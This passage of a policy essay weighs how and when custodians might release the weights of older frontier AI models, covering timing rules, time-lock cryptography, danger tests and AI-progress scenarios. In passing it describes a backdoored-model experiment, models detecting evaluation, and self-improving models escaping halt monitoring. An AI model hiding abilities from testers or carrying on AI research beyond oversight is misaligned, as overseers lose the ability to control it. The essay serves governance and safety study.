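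Part of the explanation is that a company gains little by publishing a model. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Nvidia gives models away because they help it sell chips, and IBM because they help it sell consulting. A company that mainly sells access to its own models has no second business for free models to support, and a free old model might take some customers from its cheaper new ones.

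Trade secrets are another reason to withhold weights. Weights reveal a model's size and architecture, which rivals could use to estimate what it costs to run. If the current flagship has a similar design, publishing its predecessor's weights also reveals something about the flagship. RedMonk also attributes some of American developers' reluctance to fear of distillation. Both worries should shrink as a model ages, because designs change and an outdated model is of little use for distillation.

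Legal exposure does not shrink in the same way. Models can memorise passages from their training data, and a copyright owner with the weights could search for them without the filters on a company's service. A developer might also face claims over what strangers do with a model it can no longer monitor. It could attach conditions to the release, but RedMonk points out that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a licence based on copyright would be unenforceable, and a ban on military use, for example, might bind only those who had signed a contract.

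Safety can also be a reason to keep a model's weights secret after its developer has lost its lead. That is a weak explanation for withholding GPT-3, because newer open models can do almost all the harm it could. It is a much better explanation for withholding Mythos 5, however old that model gets.

A plan to hold weights in common can't rely only on waiting until they lose their strategic value. A supplier may still refuse to hand them over because of a lawsuit or a design it still uses. Sharing the weights privately with a few governments would reduce some of the risk, since copyright owners would not get the file unless it leaked. But the governments would probably have to protect the company from legal claims or pay it.

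### The objection to staying behind

Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, objects to this pattern. His *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an "unspoken consensus" among AI companies that models behind the frontier can be open while the best stay closed. He grants that open models are easier to misuse, and that they may be impossible to withdraw if their dangers are discovered after release. But he thinks restrictions should require evidence of a certain quality, and that a small chance of catastrophe should count for less if the estimate is little more than a guess.

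Brooks also argues that others besides developers can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, security companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control dangerous materials. If the law places most of the burden on whoever controls the model, closed developers can comply more easily because they still control theirs. If those rules apply only above a certain size or cost, open developers have good reason to keep their models just below that threshold.

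He thinks the downside is "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential technology from a few companies. Users of closed models have to trust the owner's promises about privacy and continued access, whereas users of open models have a technical guarantee. He would let developers publish frontier models by default, with outside testing before release and a written account of the decision.

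Events since August 2025 have strengthened half of this argument but weakened the other half. The June 2026 cut-off was almost exactly what he had warned about, and access to year-old weights would not have replaced what customers lost. But his claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" became harder to defend in the autumn of 2026, when Britain's cyber agency linked a marked rise in attacks partly to cheap open models. The evidence now meets his standard for some restrictions on models' hacking ability, at least for long enough to repair the most exposed software.

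His prediction of a few dominant landlords has so far been too pessimistic, because Chinese developers have kept publishing strong models. But that protection is fragile, because if they stopped, a policy of releasing only older weights would let the suppliers decide how far behind everyone else would be.

### Small models instead of old ones

In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and two colleagues at the AI company Martian propose that laboratories hold back models mainly by size rather than age. Any laboratory that launches a frontier model would have to publish a small "analog" of it one to three months later, with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data, with a closely matching architecture, and then distil the large model into it. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the analog would have 14 to 140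 billion.

The purpose is safety research. Outsiders would look for flaws and fixes in the small model, and the lab would apply what they found to the large one. In one experiment they cite, researchers took a model with half a billion parameters and a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and found an adjustment to its internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. When they translated the adjustment for two larger models, it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. The larger of the two had three billion parameters, and the largest model in a related experiment had eight billion. Neither experiment shows that a fix would carry over to a model hundreds of times larger.

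Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an eight-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, of which $70,053 pays for 5,700 chip-hours of basic training. That looks too low if the analog really learns from the same data. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model would need

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ calculations.

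That is 500,000 chip-hours, or about $6 million at the paper's price per hour, if an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which is a fair rate. A leading laboratory could still afford it easily, but a rule that promised to cost less than $100,000 would cost about 60 times that much.

Several of the reasons for keeping retired flagships closed would not apply to the analog. The wide range of permitted sizes hides the exact size of the original, and the laboratory can check the small model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. The copyright problem would remain, because the training data would be the same.

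Meta has announced something similar, though no law required it. In August 2026 it presented Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from the closed Muse Spark, and described the weights as "coming soon". Before releasing them, it announced a newer version and said those weights would also be available "soon".

A small new model could be a better fallback than a large old one for a country that fears being cut off. Going by Epoch AI's 2025 finding about open models that fit on a consumer graphics card, an analog at the lower end of the range might match a flagship about a year old on many tests while needing one or two chips instead of dozens. It would probably answer fewer factual questions correctly and do worse on long tasks. Upadhyay and colleagues also want analogs to be too weak to replace the original commercially, so a laboratory that followed their proposal closely would aim to make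 them poor substitutes.

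## How old should weights be before they are released?

A custody agreement has to say when the custodians may release the weights. They could wait a fixed number of months, as xAI promised to do with Grok 3, or until the supplier has launched one or two newer models. They could wait until anyone can download an equally good open-weight model, which is close to how the withdrawn US export rule treated closed weights. Or they could ignore age and release a model only after it passes a test for dangerous capabilities. A simple example shows what release age to aim for.

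### A bargain in invented units

Write *A* for the release age and *L* for the matching lag, both in months, and let

*x* = 1 − *A*/*L*

be the share of the model's head start over open models that remains when the custodians release it. On launch day *x* is 1, and it reaches 0 when an open model catches up. Suppose the recipient gains 60*x* units from the release and the supplier loses 100*x*² units. The units and both formulas are invented. The square makes the supplier's loss shrink faster than the recipient's gain. Halfway through the lag, the recipient still gets half of its largest possible gain, but the supplier loses only a quarter of what it would have lost on launch day.

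With a lag of 8 months, the numbers are:

| Release age (months) | Recipient gains | Supplier loses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 2 | 45 | 56.3 | −11.3 |
| 3.2 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 5.6 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The surplus, 60*x* − 100*x*², is positive only when *x* is between 0 and 0.6, so the gain exceeds the loss only after 3.2 months. The surplus peaks at *x* = 0.3, or about 5.6 months. Even then the supplier loses 9 units, so it has no reason to agree unless the recipient offers something worth 9 to 18 units in return, such as money or a long contract for the supplier's newer models.

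We can also add a fixed expected harm, *H*, from leaks and misuse for any release before month 8, after which people could do the same harm with the open model. If *H* is 5 units, the window shrinks to between 4 and 7.2 months. If *H* is above 9, no release age works. Even an unlikely harm can exceed that limit, since a 1% chance of 1,000 units of harm gives an *H* of 10. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the deal, so the two parties might be tempted to leave it out of their calculations.

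If the supplier loses 100*x* instead of 100*x*², there is no window even without *H*. Waiting reduces the loss and the gain at the same rate, so the loss exceeds the gain by 40*x* at every age before month 8. The bargain therefore works only if the weights' strategic value fades faster than their practical value and the lasting harm is small.

A different lag moves the window but leaves the peak surplus at 9 units, since the formulas depend only on the share of the head start that remains:

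| Matching lag | Gain exceeds loss after | Best release age | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 months | 2.8 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 3.2 months | 5.6 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 9.6 months | 16.8 months | 24 months |

Custodians who misjudge the lag can release weights at an age that produces no surplus, or even a net loss. Suppose they release weights at 5.6 months old because they expect a lag of 8 months. If the lag turns out to be 4 months, the weights are already obsolete on release, and nobody gains or loses. If it is 14 months, as it was for GPT-4, the recipient gains 36 units and the supplier loses 36, so the surplus is zero. If it is 24 months, the recipient gains 46 units and the supplier loses 59.

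### Which inputs anyone can measure

Once the parties agree on what counts as a launch, they know the release age exactly. Researchers can measure a model's lag only after an open model has caught up with it, so they must forecast the lag of a new model.

Roodman and Bye provide some evidence for the shape of the supplier's loss. They found that the price of a new level of performance falls very fast at first and much more slowly two years later, which resembles the curve of *x*². But they measured what customers pay, and a government's strategic advantage may fade differently.

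The figures 60 and 100 are guesses, and so is the straight line for the recipient's gain. The line reaches zero when an open model catches up, which is probably too low, because a ministry that has built its systems around a particular model would still want to keep it.

*H* is the hardest input to estimate, and it can close the window by itself. Testers can find out whether a model can build working attacks on software, but nobody can say with much confidence how likely a recipient is to leak the weights or how much damage a leak would cause.

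### A fixed delay

With a fixed delay, nobody has to make a decision after the parties sign the agreement. Upadhyay and colleagues propose such a rule for small analog models, which laboratories would have to publish within three months of launching the corresponding large ones. Regulators could fine a laboratory that missed the deadline, suspend its future launches or publicly name it. xAI faced no such penalty when it missed its date for releasing Grok 3's weights.

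A supplier that wanted more time could sell a model to selected customers as a "preview" for six months and count the delay only from general release. It could also retrain the model slightly just before the deadline, rename it and claim a new delay. The agreement could prevent both by counting the delay from the day an outside customer first uses any model built on the same base.

Retraining should still lead to new safety tests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training methods, architecture or tools. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the guide together.

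The main weakness of a fixed delay is that it can't be adjusted to events. A six-month rule would have released Mythos Preview in October 2026, when open models had probably caught up only with its predecessors. For an ordinary chatbot, the same rule might release weights that nobody wants.

### Counting model generations

A supplier might prefer to release a model's weights after launching one or two successors, so that it always has a better model. In the invented example, a supplier that launches a model every four months and releases the previous model's weights at each launch produces a surplus of 5 units. If it waits for two successors, the surplus is zero.

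If weights are released after a set number of successors, the developer controls the timing, because it names its models and chooses when to launch them. A rule that released weights after three new version numbers would have released Opus 4.5 in under seven months, when Anthropic launched Opus 4.8. A rule that waited for the next whole-number version would have withheld GPT-4's weights for 29 months, until OpenAI launched GPT-5.

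An outside tester could decide what counts as a generation, for example by requiring a successor to beat the old model by a set margin. But the tester can't count a model it never sees, and a supplier could keep its successor for internal use, or offer it only to selected partners and say it has not launched. Withholding the successor can both extend the supplier's lead and delay the release of its old weights, so the rule fails when the supplier most wants to keep them.

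### Waiting for an equal open model

The third rule leaves the decision to whoever compares the models, such as AISI, CAISI or Epoch AI. It adapts to the actual lag, but in the example *A* then equals *L*, so there is no loss to the supplier or gain to the recipient.

The exception is a recipient that can't use the open model. Suppose the custodians release a three-month-old closed model because the best Chinese open model equals it. A government that refuses to use Chinese models faces a lag of about six months instead of three. For that government, *x* is 0.5 and the gain is 30 units, while the supplier loses nothing. This is the best case for the rule, although the open model might take longer to match the closed one on dangerous tasks.

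The supplier and the recipient could both game the comparison through their choice of benchmark. The supplier could insist on a difficult private test where its model still leads, while the recipient could propose one on which every strong model scores nearly full marks. The supplier could also delay a match by keeping its model away from rivals who would distil it. Since Chinese companies make the best open models, their decisions about publishing would largely determine when American weights reached America's allies.

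DeepSeek has adopted a more careful version of this rule. Under a policy published on 3 December 2026, it compares each new model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, instead of using an overall ranking.

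ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Compared with other models in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without safeguards, approval by the company's ethics committee |
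| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented proof of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

An old closed model in custody would move down these tiers without changing. It would leave L3 as soon as a company launched a better closed model, and DeepSeek's rule would then require less proof that it was safe, even though it would be no less dangerous. Moving from L2 to L1 is easier to justify, because by then anyone can download a model that is more capable in the same area. Custodians who used the scheme should therefore merge L2 and L3, and require the safety margin whenever a model is at least as capable as the best open one.

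### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A danger test limits *H* directly, whereas the other three rules rely on age or on other models. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release and a red zone where release stops. They would set the boundaries lower for open weights than for a closed service, because testers must consider what a skilled team could make the model do after retraining it. They also consider how well society can withstand the harm, so the same weights could move from yellow to green as defences improve. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab similarly expects that a model its developer holds back today may be safe to open later.

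Developers currently make most of these decisions. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, and the company separates the people who test models from those who release them, but it relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) shows how far companies' judgements can differ. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so both decisions could have been right, but outsiders had no common standard for checking them. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop one.

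A government threshold would bring its own problems. Interconnects expects officials to raise the review threshold far more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed developers lobby more effectively. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warns that restrictions tied to particular benchmarks may miss important risks. It notes that people make sexual images of children with models far below the size that US rules treated as potentially dangerous.

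The decision to release a model can also depend on which models it is compared with. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed the best closed models. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Rival open models did about as well as gpt-oss, which was a much better argument for releasing it than its gap with the best closed models.

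Thinking Machines Lab used the same comparison for Inkling, its open-weight model, and called it "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use, trained the model to bring out its worst behaviour, and gave four outside organisations early access. Custodians would need to do at least this much. These checks can still miss abilities, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and later techniques can bring out abilities that no test found.

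A danger test also fails as insurance if the supplier runs it, because the supplier can keep asking for more tests. A fixed date combined with an independent danger test would probably work best, because the date prevents endless delay and the test keeps *H* small. A closed model could pass the test if an equally capable open model already existed in the same area of risk, provided the testers had checked that the closed model would not add new abilities.

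### Locking a file until a date

A supplier that has promised a release date can still refuse when the date comes. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes two cryptographic methods for making such a promise harder to break.

One is a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve. To lock the key 42, the supplier picks two secret prime numbers, say 11 and 23, and publishes their product, 253. Starting from 2, anyone who wants the key has to square the number ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 253:

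2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71.

The supplier publishes 42 + 71 = 113, and the solver subtracts 71 to get the key. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The supplier knows the primes, so it can make the puzzle without doing all the squarings. It finds the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 10 × 22 = 220, which is 144, and then calculates 2¹⁴⁴ modulo 253, which is also 71. This shortcut saves an enormous amount of work for trillions of squarings, though almost none for ten. A real puzzle uses primes hundreds of digits long, and the supplier has to destroy the primes afterwards.

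The delay is unreliable, however. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot solved it 15 years early, after three and a half years of computing on a consumer chip. Another team with specialised hardware needed about two months, 21 times faster. At that ratio, a puzzle meant to take a year on a consumer chip would take about 17 days on the specialised hardware, and the recipient with the best hardware would get the weights first. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles were best for delays of under a month, and preferred trusted agents when the timing had to be exact.

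Those agents hold shares of a key and release them on the agreed date. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, presents a working version built on the League of Entropy, then a network of 23 computers run by companies, universities and foundations. Every 30 seconds, at least 13 of them jointly sign the number of the current round. Anyone can encrypt a file to a future round, and the signature for that round unlocks it. After that, even the person who encrypted the file can't prevent others from opening it. The supplier can add a second layer of encryption so that only the chosen recipients can read the weights.

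The network has no record of which files people have locked. If 11 operators refused to sign a round, they would block every other file locked to that round along with the weights. This makes political pressure on the operators less likely to succeed. But 13 dishonest operators could open everything early, and so could someone with a powerful enough quantum computer. The quantum risk matters more for a ten-year lock than for a six-month one.

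Such a network can easily check the date. Gailly and colleagues suggest that it could also sign when other conditions are met, which would allow a rule such as "release when an equal open model exists". People would still have to compare the models and report the result to the network, so the rule would be only as trustworthy as those people.

Custodians can also fail by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election whose result could be decrypted only with all three trustees' keys. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to cancel the election (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It then switched to a system that needs two of three keys (Slashdot, *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key*, 2025). If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, a system that needs all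 three keys fails 14% of the time, and one that needs two fails 0.7% of the time. The association could rerun its election, but a country that had just lost access to its AI could not wait for a new deposit.

### Checking that the file is the promised model

A locked file may open on time and still turn out to be worthless. Rivest and colleagues point out that the locked message "could be junk" even when the agents can prove they hold valid shares of its key. Proving something about a message without revealing it is possible in principle but difficult, so inspectors would probably have to examine the weights before anyone encrypts them.

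Inspectors could load the weights on a guarded computer on launch day, send the same questions to that copy and to the supplier's public service, and compare the answers. Suppose the supplier has substituted a weaker model that gives the same answer 99% of the time. The chance that it matches on all of 500 independent questions is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In practice, the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips, so the inspectors would have to allow for that.

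The inspectors would then watch the supplier encrypt that file and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After decrypting the file, the recipient could check that the fingerprint still matches. The deposit should also include the software and instructions needed to run the model, and the inspectors should start the model using only what is in the deposit. Otherwise a supplier could keep its promise and still leave the recipient with weights it can't run.

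### Stopping a release that has come to look dangerous

The more firmly a schedule binds the supplier, the harder it is to stop a release after someone discovers a new danger. A time lock would have prevented OpenAI from postponing its open-weight model for more safety testing, as it did in July 2025, about a week before the planned launch. OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, explained that "This one can't be deprecated", The Decoder (2025) reported.

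In the invented example, mistakenly stopping a release at the best age loses at most the surplus of 9 units, and the custodians can still release the model later. A mistaken release might do hundreds of units of harm, and nobody can reverse it. If the possible harm is 300 units, the custodians should stop the release whenever they think the probability of that harm is above 3%. This is a strong argument for having some kind of emergency stop.

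However, a recipient wants the weights because the supplier's government might cut off its access, and that government may well cite a danger when it does, as Washington did in June. If the supplier or its government could also stop a release by citing a danger, the recipient would have little more protection than a renter. Only the neutral custodians should therefore be able to stop a release, and they should have to publish test results or show them to every party in confidence.

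They could also limit how long custodians can block the release by locking two copies of the file. One copy might open at 5.6 months if five of seven custodians contribute their shares. The other might open at seven months without any shares. Any three custodians could then delay the release by about six weeks but could not cancel it, and the delay would reduce the surplus only from 9 units to 5.9. Six weeks could be enough to repair the most exposed software, but it would not help against a biological danger.

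So an unstoppable date is suitable only for a model that has passed its biological tests with a wide margin. For any other model, every copy should need the custodians' shares, so that they can cancel the release permanently by destroying the shares. Staging the release would also give them more chances to stop. *Staged release*, an online post, describes how OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, about three months apart, and could watch for problems before each larger one. According to the post, this is probably not worth doing when each step is small, but it matters more if developers are bad at assessing risks beforehand. Custodians with a single large model could first let recipients use it inside a guarded facility, and hand over the file later.

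A permanent stop gives the supplier a reason to exaggerate the danger, because the supplier then keeps its weights. The agreement could remove most of that temptation by requiring the supplier to deposit a substitute, such as a version trained without the dangerous material, or to pay the recipient the value of the lost protection.

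## What happens to the bargain if AI progress stops or speeds up?

Weights lose relative value because developers keep releasing better models and finding cheaper ways to copy old ones. A custody agreement might run for decades, and the pace of this progress could change enough in that time to make the agreed release age badly wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace has changed at least once already, with the best score on its index rising 90% faster from April 2024.

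### If governments halt AI development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for stopping AI progress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need inspectors' approval, and nobody could use more than 10²³ calculations to retrain a model that existed before the agreement. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility, where they could keep running existing models.

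A limit on training would hold back better models, but it would not stop models as capable as existing ones from getting cheaper to train. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 took 66 times the computation the limit allows. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, anyone could legally train an equal model after about 2.3 years (log 66 / log 6). The agreement therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or more capable, and research into better AI chips. If the training limit and the research restrictions both work, training an equal of GPT-5 will still take 66 times the computation allowed for as long as the agreement lasts.

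A halt freezes the ranking of models. Closed models that free models already match still have no relative value, and those that are ahead when the halt begins stay ahead indefinitely. If the halt had begun in early December 2026, when the best open model was about three months behind on general ability, the supplier's newest models would have kept that lead. Mythos Preview would probably have kept its longer lead in hacking.

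If progress stopped, a fixed release age would do the most damage. Under a twelve-month rule, the custodians would release the supplier's newest model within a year of the halt, while it was still the best in the world. In the invented bargain, the lag becomes endless, so the recipient gains 60 units and the supplier loses 100 however long they wait. A rule that released a model only after a set number of successors, or only once an equal open model existed, would release nothing more.

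This matters because countries would need inducements to join a halt. A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests offering supervised computing power, safe AI applications and technical help to those that join. It does not suggest handing over weights, but older frontier models would be an obvious addition, especially for countries that suspect the leaders of trying to stop others from catching up. However, the agreement the supplier gets in return would remove the reason the old weights were safe to give, which is that another country could build equivalent models by spending money. After the halt, a country could do that only by breaking the agreement, and a member that secretly planned to do so would want the weights most, since it could start its work from them.

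The coalition could avoid this by offering only the weights of models that a freely available model already matched when the halt began, and suspending the scheduled release of all others. That would be a weak inducement, and supervised computing is a better one, partly because the coalition can withdraw it.

Control over chips would also make up for some of the lost control over weights. The coalition would know where nearly all large clusters were, and the draft agreement provides for ways to disable them remotely. But 16 H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to load a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Someone with a leaked copy could run it, slowly, on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

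Some retraining would also remain possible. The s1 experiment needed only about 1/400 of the computation at which monitoring starts. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning on Llama, however, would have broken the limit, since it took about 2 × 10²³ calculations even if the chips ran at only 40% of full speed. Weights released before a halt could therefore keep improving a little, with no newer models to outperform them.

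A long halt would help in one way, by giving defences time to catch up. Attackers would have much the same models year after year while owners repaired and replaced their systems. After ten years, a 2026 model's hacking skills might do little harm, so custodians could release it even if it was still the best model.

A halt in only some countries would have different effects. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. American weights would keep losing value as usual, but the supplier would have no newer model to keep it ahead. If China joined the halt but some smaller states did not, those states could keep researching algorithms and chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects a state with few chips to need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage, so old weights would lose value again,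 but slowly.

### If progress doubles

Progress seems to be speeding up. From August to October 2026, staff of the evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

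The main published evidence that progress has sped up is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is still the best available estimate, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

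Suppose the frontier stands at 100 points today and custodians release weights when they are a year old. The table compares the next two years under this rule if the frontier advances 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for reasoning models, and if it advances twice as fast.

| Pace of progress | Frontier in two years | Year-old weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 128 | 114 | 14 |
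| 28 points a year | 156 | 128 | 28 |

Under the same rule, the weights released at the faster pace trail the frontier by twice as much, so the supplier gives up less of its lead. But they score 128, as much as the best model would have scored at the slower pace, so releasing them is more dangerous for everyone else.

A supplier under pressure from its allies might then agree to halve the release age to six months, since that would restore the old gap of 14 points. The released weights would score 142. Defenders would also have half as long to prepare, even though faster AI progress does not by itself speed up vaccine trials or hospital upgrades.

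Acceleration could lengthen or shorten the matching lag. Suppose open models are four months behind when the leader's pace rises 1.9-fold. If open developers continue at the old pace, after a year they will be eight months' progress beyond where the leader was when it sped up. The leader covered that distance in 8 / 1.9 = 4.2 months, so the lag will have grown to 7.8 months. If open developers speed up as much as the leader, the lag shrinks to 2.1 months. The best release age in the invented bargain would be about five and a half months in the first case and one and a half in the second.

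METR's lower figure for all developers might suggest that Anthropic is pulling away. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports two other explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The short lag of the best open model in December suggests that at least one follower has kept up so far. Custodians would have to remeasure the lag every few months, because a year-old figure could be wrong by a factor of two.

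### Old weights that can do research

METR tentatively estimates that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Old weights might therefore help their holder produce new ones.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on how much research its agents can do. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

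If better models explain most of the rise, seven-month-old weights are half as good as new ones at the shorter tasks and a little over a third as good at the longer ones. Better tools and more practised researchers probably explain some of the rise, so the old weights may be better than that.

A model's age matters more when nobody is there to correct its mistakes. If success on each task is independent, a project of five of the shorter tasks would be completed without help 2% of the time at October's rate and 0.06% of the time at March's. Old weights are therefore useful research assistants for a country that already has good AI researchers, but not yet a substitute for researchers in a country that lacks them.

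Experiments also need computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her model, experiments and research labour matter equally, so that

*R* = √(*K* × *W*),

where *R* is the rate at which researchers improve their algorithms, *K* is the computing power for experiments and *W* is the amount of research work. She estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. With *K* held constant, *W* has to rise by the square of that, four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

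Under the same formula, old weights would do little to help a recipient with few chips keep up with the leader. Suppose the recipient has as many researchers as the leader but a hundredth of the computing power. Without AI, it improves its algorithms at √0.01, or a tenth, of the leader's original rate. If old weights multiply its researchers' work by five, its rate rises to √0.05, or 0.22. But if the leader's newer models multiply its own work by ten, the leader's rate rises to √10, or 3.2. The recipient's research more than doubles in speed but falls from a tenth of the leader's pace to a fourteenth. Running the agents is also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day.

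For now, old weights threaten the supplier's lead very little by this route. The danger is a future model that needs no human help. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says people still set the company's research priorities, and gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

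If OpenAI meets that target, custodians with a two-year rule would release the model's weights in March 2030, and the model would still be as good at research as when it was finished. The recipient would no longer be limited to an ageing model, because that model could design its own successor. The recipient might never catch up with the supplier, but anyone with a copy and enough chips could start a new line of increasingly capable models, with whatever safety precautions they chose.

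Such a release would also make a later halt much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, because the models could find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. For decrypted weights, the only way to impose such controls would be through the chips. Custodians should therefore test for AI research ability as a separate danger, alongside hacking and biology, and refuse to release a model that can carry on AI research alone, whatever its age.

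Cotra also considers the possibility that the acceleration keeps compounding, which on a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Year-old weights would then have almost no strategic value and, for the same reason, be nearly useless as insurance.

### Frontier models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart. From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

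Under any rule tied to the public frontier, custodians will therefore misjudge how far behind the frontier a model is. Suppose a supplier's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones. Weights that seem to be a year behind are really a year and a half behind, and an open model that seems three months behind is nine months behind. The supplier loses less by releasing its old weights than it would appear from its public models, so it could accept a shorter release age, but it has no reason to tell the recipients this.

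The recipients might make the opposite mistake and think they had secured something close to the best AI available, when the supplier was using much stronger models for its own research. If the supplier stopped launching new models, open models would soon match its last public one, and the measured lag would fall towards zero. Custodians might conclude that the supplier's lead had disappeared just as it was growing fastest. They could still safely release the matched weights, since equally capable models would already be freely available, but they would never receive more valuable ones.

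Keeping models internal also weakens two of the arguments about defence. If a company keeps a dangerous model to itself, defenders elsewhere can't use it to prepare, and may first encounter its abilities in an open model that criminals can download the same day. Defenders also can't count on having better models than the attackers if the better models never leave the company.

An outside inspector could correct for some of this by telling the custodians how far ahead the company's internal models are. A company will sometimes allow this kind of inspection, as Anthropic did when it let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. Custodians would need to receive the inspector's figure in confidence, under a contract that did not let the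 supplier edit it.

### If open releases become rarer

Open-weight models have kept the matching lag short, but companies may stop publishing them. In July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that within about six months the US government would probably ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. In early December, with about a month left, people could still download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

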